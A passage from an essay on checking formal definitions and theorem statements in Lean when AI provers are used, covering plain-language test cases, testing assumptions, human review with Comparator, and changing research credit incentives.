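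Researchers should also keep a fixed list of test cases in ordinary language, such as the five-and-ten problem and the building with two lamps. If the cases exist only in formal language, changing a definition can change their meaning too. For each new definition, researchers should prove small lemmas that check it against the list. Over a third of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are simple tests or basic facts about definitions. A test that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have immediately exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients. The list should also include the cases that made the question hard, such as an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

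Provers can help test a theorem's assumptions. A researcher can ask for an example that satisfies all of them, which guards against theorems that are true only because they apply to nothing. She can also ask whether the theorem still holds without each assumption in turn. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 originally contained an unintended extra condition, but the AI system's proof never used it, so the result held without it. If removing an assumption makes the theorem false, the counterexample often shows whether the assumption excludes a technicality or the main difficulty.

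A person still has to review the definitions. *Formal Conjectures* requires reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Once reviewers approve a statement and its definitions, Comparator can confirm that a prover hasn't changed them. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, similarly recommend that people make the modelling choices, since people can be held accountable for them.

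Even a small field can review the definitions and the theorem's statement, because they may fill a few pages when the proof fills thousands. A good reviewer would be someone who didn't write the definitions. She could read only the formal version and explain it in plain words, and the author could compare her explanation with the original question.

Changing what people get credit for would address the incentive directly. Harvard CMSA recommends crediting new questions and clear exposition, and giving less credit for being first to prove something that AI tools can prove easily. Funders of agent foundations could go further and count a convincing refutation of a definition as a result. A researcher who spent a year ruling out a plausible account of trust would then have something to report besides theorems about it.
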